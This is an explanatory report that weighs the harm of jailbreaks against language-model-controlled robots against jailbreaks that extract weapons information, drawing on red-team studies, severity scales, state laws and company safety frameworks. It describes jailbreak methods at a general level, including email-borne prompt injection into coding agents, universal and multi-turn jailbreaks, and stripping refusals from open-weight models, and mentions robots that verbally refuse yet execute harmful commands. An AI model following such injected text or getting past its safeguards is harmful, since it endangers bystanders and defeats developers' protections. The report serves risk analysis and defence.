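# Robot jailbreaks and weapons-information jailbreaks: comparing the worst harm each can do

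## Two kinds of jailbreak and the dispute over which is worse

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. The term is most common in work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for bomb-building instructions. Jailbreaks often get around these refusals by disguising the request or placing it in a fictional setting.

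Language models now also control robots, so a jailbreak can cause a physical action as well as produce text. The text that matters for catastrophic risk is information that helps someone make a weapon. Robot and text jailbreaks use many of the same methods, but their results have little in common, and people who work on AI safety appear to disagree about which result is worse.

### How a language model controls a robot

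In the older arrangement, the language model is a planner. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) divides such a system into four parts. The language model takes a request like "clean the kitchen" and a description of what the sensors detect, and breaks the request into steps. A translation part turns each step into a command that the machine can run. The motors and grippers carry out the command, and a feedback loop returns the outcome to the model so that it can correct the plan.

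The Go2, a robot dog that the Chinese company Unitree sells for as little as $3,500, works in this way. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, the first paper to present an automated jailbreak for such machines, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) recovered the hidden instructions that Unitree gives the dog's language model. The instructions list 24 functions, which are short named commands to walk a set distance, turn, sit down, take a picture and so on. The owner speaks, the model answers with a few lines of code that call some of these functions, and the robot's software runs the code. The model only chooses functions and fills in their numbers, and never drives a motor directly, but Robey and colleagues could still assemble every harmful task on their list for the dog from these ordinary functions.

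A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, combining perception, planning and control in one step instead of choosing from a menu of actions. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, explain that it predicts those movements much as a chatbot predicts the next fragment of text. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, point out that such a model may never expose its plan, so a safety filter has less to check before the robot moves. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which text jailbreaks gave attackers access to the full range of movements of commonly used models, often with effects that lasted well beyond a single step.

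Sun and Zhang (2026) introduced a third arrangement in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, connecting general coding agents, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to a robot arm. The agent sees through a camera and writes its own control code, with no training on that robot or task. Vision-language-action models, by contrast, need new data and further training whenever the task or the machine changes. Like the older planners, a coding agent writes code, but it also has access to web pages, files and email. An outsider can therefore hide an instruction in an email that the agent will read while doing a legitimate task. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and it fits the definition of a jailbreak whenever the hidden text gets the model past its safeguards.

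### One request to a chatbot and one to a robot

Suppose a chatbot refuses to help someone make a weapon that could kill many people, but the person finds a jailbreak that works and gets an answer. Nobody has been harmed yet. The answer may be correct, wrong in a way that a beginner would not notice, or correct but not detailed enough to use. Someone still has to understand it, obtain materials, do the practical work and carry out an attack, and they may fail or give up at any stage. But the person can keep the answer, copy it, send it to others and come back with further questions.

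Now suppose someone tells a wheeled robot to run into a person standing nearby. The model again refuses, and a jailbreak again gets past the refusal. This time the output is a command to move forward. The robot's software runs it, and if the robot is heavy and fast enough, it injures the person within seconds, without anyone having to make another decision. But the command is of almost no use elsewhere, because rolling two metres forward is dangerous only when someone is in the robot's path.

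Robots are hard to protect from jailbreaks because the harm an order can do depends on the robot's surroundings. Huang and colleagues note that an order to move forward may be safe in open space and catastrophic near a cliff or a human operator, so a filter that checks only the wording of a request will miss much of the danger. By contrast, most people would recognise a request for bomb-building instructions as harmful wherever it appears.

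The same dependence makes attacks harder, because the model must both agree to a harmful request and produce commands that the particular machine can run. Jailbreaks designed for chatbots often fail on robots because the model agrees but writes a story or calls functions that the robot does not have. Huang and colleagues also describe the reverse failure, in which a model declines in words but issues the harmful command anyway. Counting refusals is therefore a poor way to measure a robot's safety.

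### Information hazards, uplift and the baseline

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual term for the danger in the chatbot case. An information hazard, as Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines it, is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may do harm or help someone to do it. Bostrom sorts these hazards by what the information consists of, and three of the types bear on weapons:

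- A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear bomb.
- An idea hazard lies in a general idea that a well-prepared person could develop without the details.
- An attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to an especially potent fact, even one already in print. There are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary who learns which of them are promising has a much shorter search.

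A jailbroken chatbot that only selects and arranges public facts may still save an attacker a long search. Such attention hazards complicate the common reassurance that everything chatbots reveal is already on the internet.

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so a confident but mistaken answer from a jailbroken chatbot does not qualify, even if it causes harm in other ways. In a footnote, Bostrom also sets aside the harm that words do as commands. A dictator's order to invade does great damage, but not because anyone has learned a dangerous fact. A robot jailbreak works much like that order, because its words do harm when a machine carries them out. By this reading, most text jailbreaks that yield accurate weapons information are information hazards, and most robot jailbreaks are not. This classification does not establish which kind is worse, and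 Bostrom's paper catalogues the various hazards without settling how common or serious they are.

How serious a jailbreak is depends on what it changes for the attacker. The baseline is the set of tools and information the attacker has without the jailbreak. Uplift is how much more the attacker can do with the AI system than without it. If an attacker would succeed with probability *p*₀ using the baseline alone and *p*₁ using the model as well, the uplift in the chance of success is *p*₁ − *p*₀. A jailbreak that works every time but produces a page from a common textbook has an uplift close to zero.

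AI companies use this kind of reasoning to grade their models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model belongs in the lowest tier if it offers minimal advantage over public information or search engines, or gives experts a small amount of help. It reaches the second if it gives novices meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The year matters because, against a baseline that included last year's chatbots, each new model would seem to add little, even if the models together had added a great deal.

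The harm from a robot jailbreak also has to be compared with what someone could do without one. The owner of a Go2 robot dog can steer it from a phone app without a jailbreak. Robey's *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog*, a plain-language account of the 2024 research, describes a version of the same dog with a flamethrower on its back, which sells for less than $10,000 and can be controlled through the same app. Someone who already owns that machine and wants to burn something gains very little from a jailbreak. A jailbreak adds more for an attacker who can reach someone else's robot.

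### The two positions

The first position is that robot jailbreaks are the more serious problem. Robey and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the vulnerabilities of robots controlled by language models are "significantly more serious" than those of chatbots. They reason that safeguards on a chatbot mainly block harmful text, whereas a robot can physically harm people, its surroundings or itself. Robey adds that targeted internet searches can already turn up most of what jailbreaks extract from chatbots. Perlo and colleagues, including Robey, similarly write that AI systems with bodies can "more easily cause immediate physical damage" than purely virtual ones. This contrast has since become standard in the field. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) notes that a chatbot that misunderstands an instruction produces incorrect text, while a robot that does so can cause collisions, property damage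 and injuries. Liu and colleagues likewise observe that harmful output from a text-only model typically stays "in the information domain".

These statements concern how directly an output leads to harm more than how many people the harm could reach. Robey and colleagues were comparing robots with chatbots in general, and their examples of harmful text were instructions for bombs and illegal drugs, not for weapons that could kill as many people as an epidemic. In the same paper, they grant that the technology does not yet pose a "truly catastrophic risk", because the robots they attacked lacked the awareness and reasoning to do harm without carefully aimed prompts in a suitable setting, and attacks on two of the three required physical access to the machine.

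Both reasons are weaker now than in 2024. The agents that Sun and Zhang tested could work out on their own how to move a robot arm through an unfamiliar task, and an attacker could reach them from anywhere by planting an email. But the agents still controlled only a single arm, and greater skill does not by itself increase the number of people that arm can reach.

The opposing argument is that weapons-information jailbreaks are worse because they could cause harm on a larger scale. A robot hurts the people near it, whereas weapons information could contribute to an attack that kills thousands or millions, especially if the weapon is a disease that spreads from person to person. On this view, the possible death toll matters more than the many steps between text and injury.

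This second position is an inference from what AI laboratories prioritise, not a view that any laboratory has published about robots. The main evidence is the list of dangers that OpenAI tracks. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI released in May 2026, covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. Neither list has a category for robots. The lists may change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that the company was preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework*.

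The missing category is weak evidence that OpenAI considers robots less dangerous. OpenAI says it puts biological evaluations first because biological threats are potentially more severe, but it is comparing them with chemical, nuclear and radiological threats, not with robots. The company also wrote the newer framework to satisfy particular laws in California and the European Union, so its list partly reflects legislators' concerns. The document does cover physical machinery under another heading. A model reaches the highest weapons tier if, once connected to tools and equipment, it could carry out the whole production of a biological threat without human help. For such a model, the distinction between a text jailbreak and a robot jailbreak is less clear.

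The priorities show that OpenAI regards weapons assistance as a possible source of catastrophe and has not singled out robots as another. That is some evidence for the second position, though weaker than an explicit comparison would be. The two positions may be compatible, since a jailbroken robot could be more likely to injure somebody this year and a jailbroken chatbot could be more likely to contribute to a disaster.

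Testing whether both are true requires a measure of harm, so this report starts with one. It then examines how far the damage from each kind of jailbreak could spread and what has to happen before anyone gets hurt, and weighs the evidence on weapons information and on robots. Next, it adjusts the comparison for what attackers can already do with cars and drones and for the risk of getting caught. Finally, it uses these results to work out when robots would become the greater danger and how to divide safety effort until then.

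## Choosing the measure of harm

The harm from a jailbreak can be measured in at least three ways, and how robot and weapons-information jailbreaks compare may depend on which is used. The harm ceiling is the most harm that one successful attack of a given kind could plausibly do. Expected harm is the average over all outcomes, weighted by probability, including the many attempts that do no harm. Expected harm above the baseline is expected harm minus the harm that the same attackers would have done without the jailbreak.

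### When each measure is right

A city planning its hospitals' response to an attack needs to know the harm ceiling, because the plan has to work in the worst plausible case. The ceiling is also useful as a first screen when nobody can estimate a probability. Its weakness is that it depends on which scenarios count as plausible. Anyone can raise a robot's ceiling by imagining the robot inside a chemical plant, or raise the ceiling for weapons information by imagining a more contagious disease. Comparing two ceilings is useful only if their scenarios are about equally plausible.

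Expected harm is a better guide for dividing money or staff between risks because it puts frequent small harms and rare large ones on one scale. Calculating it requires probabilities, which are guesses for attacks that have rarely or never happened. It also gives one disaster that kills a million people the same weight as a million separate deaths spread over centuries. Someone who thinks the single disaster is worse, because it would also wreck the hospitals and governments that survivors need, can explicitly give it extra weight and still use expected harm to compare the risks.

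Expected harm above the baseline is the right measure for judging safeguards against jailbreaks, because a safeguard prevents only the harm that the jailbreak adds. If an attacker would otherwise have driven a car into the same crowd, blocking the robot may save nobody. But total expected harm is the right measure for deciding how many vaccines to stockpile, because vaccines reduce the harm from an epidemic whether or not the attacker used a chatbot.

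The comparison between robots and weapons information is mostly about what jailbreaks add, which a short formula expresses:

**Added annual harm = attempts × (probability of success with the jailbreak × harm with it − probability of success without it × harm without it)**

An attempt here is one person or group trying to hurt people with the jailbreak's help, and harm is the average number of deaths per successful attempt. Let *N* be the number of attempts, *p* the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the harm, with subscript 1 for values with the jailbreak and 0 for values without it. The added harm is then *N* × (*p*₁*h*₁ − *p*₀*h*₀). If the jailbreak changes only the chance of success, *h*₁ and *h*₀ both equal *h*, and the added harm is *N* × *h* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀), or attempts times harm times uplift.

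If someone would never have tried an attack without the jailbreak, the second term is zero and all the harm they do counts as added. Others would have tried something else, and for them the second term has to describe the attack they would have carried out. The result can even be negative, because an attacker who trusts a jailbroken chatbot's confident mistakes may fail when they would have done more harm using a library.

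### An example with invented figures

Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose weapons information from jailbroken chatbots has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of leading to an attack that kills a million people. The expected harm is 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000, or 100 deaths a year. Suppose also that jailbroken robots kill five people every year. The expected harm from weapons information is then 20 times larger.

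Almost nobody would see that difference. In 9,999 years out of 10,000, robots kill five people and weapons information kills none. Over a century, there is about a 99 percent chance that the weapons attack never happens, in which case robots would have killed 500 people and chatbots none. A clean record is good evidence only against risks that are fairly common. If the yearly chance of an attack were one in ten, there would be about a 35 percent chance of a decade without one, and a century without one would be almost impossible.

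The ranking depends on the guess that the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 200,000 the two risks are equal, and below that robot jailbreaks are worse. Two careful people's estimates could easily differ by a factor of 20 for an event this rare.

The ranking can also change with the baseline, which is what the attackers could have done without a jailbreak. The table breaks the same two risks into attempts and includes a guess at that baseline.

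| Invented figures | Weapons information | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | 10 |
| Chance of success with the jailbreak | 5 in a million | 1 in 2 |
| Chance of success without it | 4 in a million | 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per success | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Expected deaths per year | 100 | 5 |
| Expected deaths that the jailbreak adds | 20 | 3 |

The weapons-information jailbreak still does about seven times as much harm as the robot jailbreak, rather than twenty times. If the attackers' chance without the jailbreak were 4.9 in a million instead of 4, the jailbreak would add only two deaths a year, fewer than the robot jailbreak would. No experiment could directly measure such a small difference in the attackers' chance, so researchers have to study the separate steps of an attack and reason from those.

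The main mistake here is to compare the worst case of one risk with the average of the other. Someone who compares the million deaths of a weapons attack with the five that robots cause in a normal year gets a ratio of 200,000 to 1, although the expected harms differ by only 20 to 1. The same mistake can make robots seem the greater danger, if someone compares an imagined attack by thousands of hijacked robots with the zero deaths from chatbot-assisted weapons so far. The mistake is easy to make in the existing dispute, because one side stresses how direct the harm is and the other how large it could be.

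### What laws and companies count as catastrophic

Anyone who cares only about catastrophic harm also has to choose a cutoff for what counts as catastrophic. In the invented example, robots that kill one person at a time add nothing to catastrophic risk, no matter how many years the killings continue.

California has written a cutoff into law. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three kinds of conduct:

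- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A weapons-information jailbreak fits the first item closely. The legislature also set a baseline by excluding information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (the broad class of AI models that includes those behind chatbots). This excludes a page from a textbook, but it may not exclude a model's selection of the most promising facts from hundreds of papers, because it's possible that no single public source contains anything similar.

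A robot attack could meet California's definition too, but less easily. A single household robot is unlikely to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident, as the definition requires, though a hijacked fleet might. The second kind of conduct fits best, because running a person down is assault or murder when a human does it. But the model must also act without "meaningful human oversight", and a robot jailbreak involves a human attacker. If the attacker steers the robot step by step, a court could find that the model had human supervision, even though the supervisor was malicious. An attacker who gives one general order and walks away comes closer to meeting the requirement, but the legislature did not define the phrase, so the question is open. The third kind of conduct fits less well, because in a hijacking another person takes control from the owner, and the model need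 not evade anyone.

The law also applies only to frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A smaller vision-language-action model that controls a robot is outside this definition, however many people the robot injures.

In November 2026 California published recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing and emergency shutdown powers. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them. They are proposals, so the 2025 definition still applies.

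New York has adopted the same definition in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Older summaries, such as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), give a threshold of 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, which was correct at the time. The amendment in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced it with California's figure of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and adopted the same three kinds of conduct and exclusion for public information. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A robot attack would face the same obstacles under New York's law as under California's. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier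 AI, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

OpenAI uses two cutoffs that are far apart. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with such laws, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. Serious injuries don't count toward the 50, which makes the threshold slightly harder for a robot attack to reach. But the framework's loss-of-control category covers autonomous conduct that would be murder or assault if a human did it, so a robot attack could qualify there without a separate category for robots.

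In the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This threshold is dozens of times higher in lives and hundreds of times higher in money. A robot attack would come near it only by involving a very large fleet or setting off a larger disaster, such as a release of toxic gas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company treats a capability as relevant only if the danger is severe, plausible, measurable, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Robot attacks would easily count as immediate but might not count as severe.

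OpenAI may not keep the higher cutoff in its planned rewrite of the framework. But it was still applying that cutoff on September 1, 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the framework's critical level for cyberattacks.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, used a cutoff of similar size. It gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe, and specified harm that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model. A robot attack would meet the direct-causation condition more easily than a chatbot's advice would, but it would be unlikely to kill thousands of people. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, so this wording may no longer apply.

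Google DeepMind came closest to the third measure. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it asked whether a model's help to attackers would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale. A large enough robot attack could meet that standard, but the framework had no misuse category for robots, only for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

Whether a robot jailbreak could be catastrophic depends heavily on whose cutoff one uses. A jailbreak of existing machines could conceivably cause 50 casualties, but causing several thousand would require a much more elaborate scenario. Weapons information could in principle cause enough casualties to pass every cutoff.

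### A severity scale for individual jailbreaks

A cutoff cannot rank two jailbreaks that fall on the same side of it. In 2026 Anthropic proposed a finer measure, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, for jailbreaks that help with computer attacks. Quartz (2026) reported that an incident involving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model had convinced the company that the industry lacked a consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks, and that it was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Around the same time, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) urged the US government to set up its own process for assessing a jailbreak's severity and deciding how to respond.

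In the draft, Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score of 4 requires output at the level of an expert, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Output that an expert must sort through to find the useful parts scores lower.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero.
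- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder has kept confidential, gets zero.

The sum of the four scores determines a band: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may not lower the result, but they may raise it, for example when no fix is likely soon or when combining the jailbreak with others makes it more dangerous.

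If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is. The formula for added harm also gives zero, for any number of attempts, when an attacker can do no more with the jailbreak than without it, because the two terms in the brackets cancel.

Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If a jailbroken model did the same thing today, the gain over the baseline would be zero and the severity would be CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

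Capabilities can lose their novelty quickly in computer security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) makes a related point, that extreme-risk thresholds are hard to set because an advanced capability today may become common defensive practice later. But with a moving baseline, a jailbreak of one chatbot can score low merely because rival chatbots give the same dangerous help. OpenAI avoids this problem by using a fixed 2021 baseline, and California avoids it by not counting foundation models as public sources. Anthropic's moving baseline is better for deciding how urgently to fix one jailbreak, while a fixed baseline is better for deciding whether AI as a whole has raised the risk.

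Applying Anthropic's scale to both kinds of jailbreak is a useful test of what a severity score should include, although Anthropic did not write it for robots or for weapons information. The robot example in the table below is the 2024 attack by Robey and colleagues on the Go2 robot dog. In the text example, which is imaginary, a specialist spends months finding a jailbreak that makes a chatbot give accurate, expert-level help with a biological weapon, and reports it to the developer in confidence. The ratings are rough judgements, not official scores.

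| Axis | Robot jailbreak | Text jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Close to zero for the dog's owner, who can steer it from an app; higher for an outsider who takes over someone else's dog | High if the help goes beyond what attackers can find elsewhere; zero if it does not |
| Breadth | Fairly high, since one automated method produced every harmful task on the researchers' list | High if it works for questions about every stage of the project; low if it works for only one |
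| Ease of weaponization | High, because the model itself moves the robot | High if only skill with chatbots counts; low if laboratory work counts |
| Discoverability | Full score, because the researchers published the method | Zero while the finder keeps it confidential |

For the dog's owner, scoring stops at the first row and the result is CJS-0. For an outsider, the robot jailbreak could score well on all four axes, and it might rank above the text jailbreak, which gets no points for discoverability. That ranking would be a reasonable guide to which jailbreak is easier to use this week but a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because none of the axes counts victims. The size of the harm affects the result only because the top score for capability gain mentions severe consequences and because assessors can raise the final result. A robot dog that knocks one person down the stairs could therefore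 be placed in the same band as advice that contributes to an epidemic.

The third axis has a different problem, because Anthropic uses it to measure skill with language models. That leaves out relatively little in computer security, where writing a working attack is most of the job, but with a biological weapon, most of the work may remain after the chatbot has answered. The scale needs less adjustment for robots, since Anthropic's list of prohibited cyber uses already includes the digital sabotage of physical processes such as transport and medical devices, and remotely hijacking a robot fleet is not very different. To compare the two kinds of jailbreak fairly, an assessor would have to add one axis for the number of people a single success could harm and another for the practical work that remains after the model has produced its output.

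## How far the harm from one jailbreak can spread

The number of people that one successful jailbreak can harm depends partly on how easily someone can repeat it. Text is very easy to repeat. Someone who gets weapons information out of a chatbot once can post it online, and each new copy takes no more effort than the last. The AI company can close the account and fix the weakness, but it cannot delete copies on other people's computers. It also won't detect the people who read those copies through its monitoring, because they never contact the chatbot.

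The wording of a robot jailbreak is just as easy to copy, but every attack also needs a machine, a person within its reach and time to act. To use a thousand Go2 robot dogs, an attacker would have to buy them for about $3.5 million or take over other people's, and then get each one near a victim. A flaw shared by a whole fleet could let the attacker take over many machines at once, but each robot could still hurt only the people around it.

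Using a jailbreak *n* times costs roughly *F* + *n* × *c*, where *F* is the cost of finding it and *c* is the cost of each use. If a jailbreak costs $10,000 to find and a thousand people share the resulting text, finding it costs $10 per person. Sharing reduces the cost per person much less for robot jailbreaks, because a thousand robot dogs still cost $3,500 each.

A copied answer is less useful than a working jailbreak, because someone who has only the text can't ask the model follow-up questions or get its help when an experiment goes wrong. Attackers can also share the jailbreak itself, or an open-weight model, a model whose parameters anyone can download, run privately and alter.

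| What people share | Cost of one more use | Whether anyone can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's answer | Almost nothing to read | No |
| A jailbreak for a chatbot that runs on a company's servers | Almost nothing | Yes, if the company finds the weakness and fixes it |
| An open-weight model with its refusals removed | A download and the computers to run it | No |
| A jailbreak for a robot | A machine, a nearby target and time | Partly, since the manufacturer can update the software and bystanders may be able to stop the machine |

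### How well biology safeguards hold

How easily a jailbreak can be copied matters only if jailbroken chatbots can provide dangerous information, and in 2025 they probably could. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, the institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, which makes it far more useful for a weapons project than one that works for a single request. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

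The Institute also found that biology safeguards were improving quickly at some companies. On one leading model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse. On another, released six months later, the same task took more than seven hours and required a new technique. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer. Companies had concentrated their defences on biology. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the Institute's researchers, gives jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Seven hours may deter someone who is merely curious, but it is a short time for a group that expects to spend months on a weapon.

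In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A computer chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. The researchers tried the attacks on harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one area.

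The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated cost of $58 and $278 per jailbreak, respectively. Of the tester's 500 combinations, 385 were universal for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither search found any for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's public summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of finding one for those models by the same method at more than $14,000, if one exists.

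In the full paper, $58 is the average cost of an attack that is universal in at least one area, although the summary describes it as the cost of an attack that worked in every area. It is therefore not the price of help with a biological weapon. The tester's combinations included 10 universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, so Grok 4.5 was harder to break in biology even though its safeguards were weak overall.

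The biology results may still make the models look safer than they are. When Timm and colleagues checked their automated scoring against human judgements, it had missed 33 percent of the successful biology jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67 percent on average, below the 75 percent cutoff. The scoring did detect the 10 biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, but a count of zero is weaker evidence of safety in biology than in the other areas. The human judges were also not weapons experts. They checked that answers were specific and consistent, which does not establish that they were correct.

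The study also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can be especially effective against well-defended models but cost more to run. This omission may explain why another test from the same month seems to contradict it. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco drew information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. Some of their attacks succeeded up to 88 percent of the time. But information about biological weapons can mean anything from encyclopaedia facts to working instructions, so the success rate is a poor measure of how much an attacker would gain.

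Safeguards can also change within weeks of a test. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it used classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers) to send most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in July, under these broad restrictions. In August, Anthropic narrowed the classifiers and cut the number of biology requests they diverted by about 85 percent, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The narrower classifiers still divert questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, but the July result does not directly show how well they resist jailbreaks.

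Anthropic had reason to begin so cautiously, because its own assessments indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious actor. In discussing the model's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic said it aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. That would limit how far a jailbreak spreads, but it would not help with an answer that had already leaked.

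OpenAI has since released stronger models, and reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio then tested the next version before its November release. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version with full safeguards refused every request in a test of whether an AI agent would help someone evade DNA order screening. An early version with its biology classifiers switched off refused only 2.1 percent of requests. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

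That episode shows why a second layer of protection matters. If OpenAI had released the early version, the model itself would have done almost nothing to stop a jailbreak that got past the classifiers. But the test measured only refusals of direct requests, so it didn't show how long a determined expert would need to get past both layers. In biology, low-effort, fixed attacks seem to have stopped working against the best-defended models, but nobody has shown that these models would withstand a patient attacker who adapts.

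### The weakest model and the open-weight gap

An attacker does not have to use the best-defended model. When FAR.AI measured how well some models withheld harmful answers, its researchers needed examples to decide what a harmful answer looked like. They got them from another model, a jailbroken one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, by giving it each of their 360 test requests ten times.

Open-weight models are the hardest to protect. The UK AI Security Institute explains that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and that whoever runs the model can switch off any separate monitoring. The developer cannot fix a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded. Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Unlike a copied page of text, a downloaded model can also answer follow-up questions in private.

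The main limit on this route is that open-weight models are less capable, and estimates of how far behind they are vary:

- The UK AI Security Institute gave a gap of four to eight months in late 2025, based on outside data.
- The research group Epoch AI measured an average of four months between January and May 2026, using an index that combines many tests of general ability.
- In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.
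- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, so the private results may be the better guide.

None of these estimates is specific to biology. If the gap in biology is also four to ten months, an open-weight model that matches the Fable 5 of June 2026 would appear between October 2026 and April 2027. Developers may be able to delay that by removing dangerous material from the training data. The Institute found early evidence that this can keep a model from learning harmful skills while preserving useful ones, but it's unclear how precise or effective the method is in practice.

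Strong safeguards on closed models therefore mostly give governments and companies time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. The Institute calls this interval an adaptation buffer. The assumption that people can get weapons-relevant information from AI is weaker for the best closed models than it was in 2025, but still holds for AI models as a whole.

### How much damage one machine can do

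Copying a jailbreak prompt does not make a robot heavier or faster, so it does not increase the energy the robot can deliver in a collision. That energy is at most the robot's kinetic energy, ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass in kilograms and *v* its speed in metres per second. A robot dog like the Go2 weighs about 15 kg. At 3 metres per second, a running pace for a machine of that size, its kinetic energy is ½ × 15 × 3², or about 70 joules, roughly the same as an adult walking at a normal pace. At 5 metres per second, it would still be less than 200 joules.

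A 2,000 kg car moving at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour) has 225,000 joules of kinetic energy, about as much as 3,300 of the dogs combined. Speed matters more than weight because energy rises with the square of speed, so the same car moving twice as fast has four times the energy. Whether one jailbroken machine can kill several people in a collision depends far more on the kind of machine than on how clever the jailbreak was.

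Kinetic energy leaves out several ways in which a light robot could do serious harm:

- A blade concentrates a small force on a narrow edge, so 70 joules can be enough for a fatal wound.
- A robot can start a fire, in which case the energy comes from whatever burns. A litre of petrol releases more than 30 million joules, over a hundred times the energy of the moving car. The robot dog with a flamethrower is dangerous for this reason, not because of its weight.
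- A load can be far more dangerous than the machine that carries it. If a robot delivers a bomb, its own weight and speed hardly matter.
- Some victims cannot move away. A robot arm can keep pressing on a person it has trapped, because its motors continue to supply energy after the first contact. A push at the top of a staircase also lets gravity do most of the work: a 70 kg adult who falls three metres gains about 2,000 joules, roughly 30 times what the dog had.

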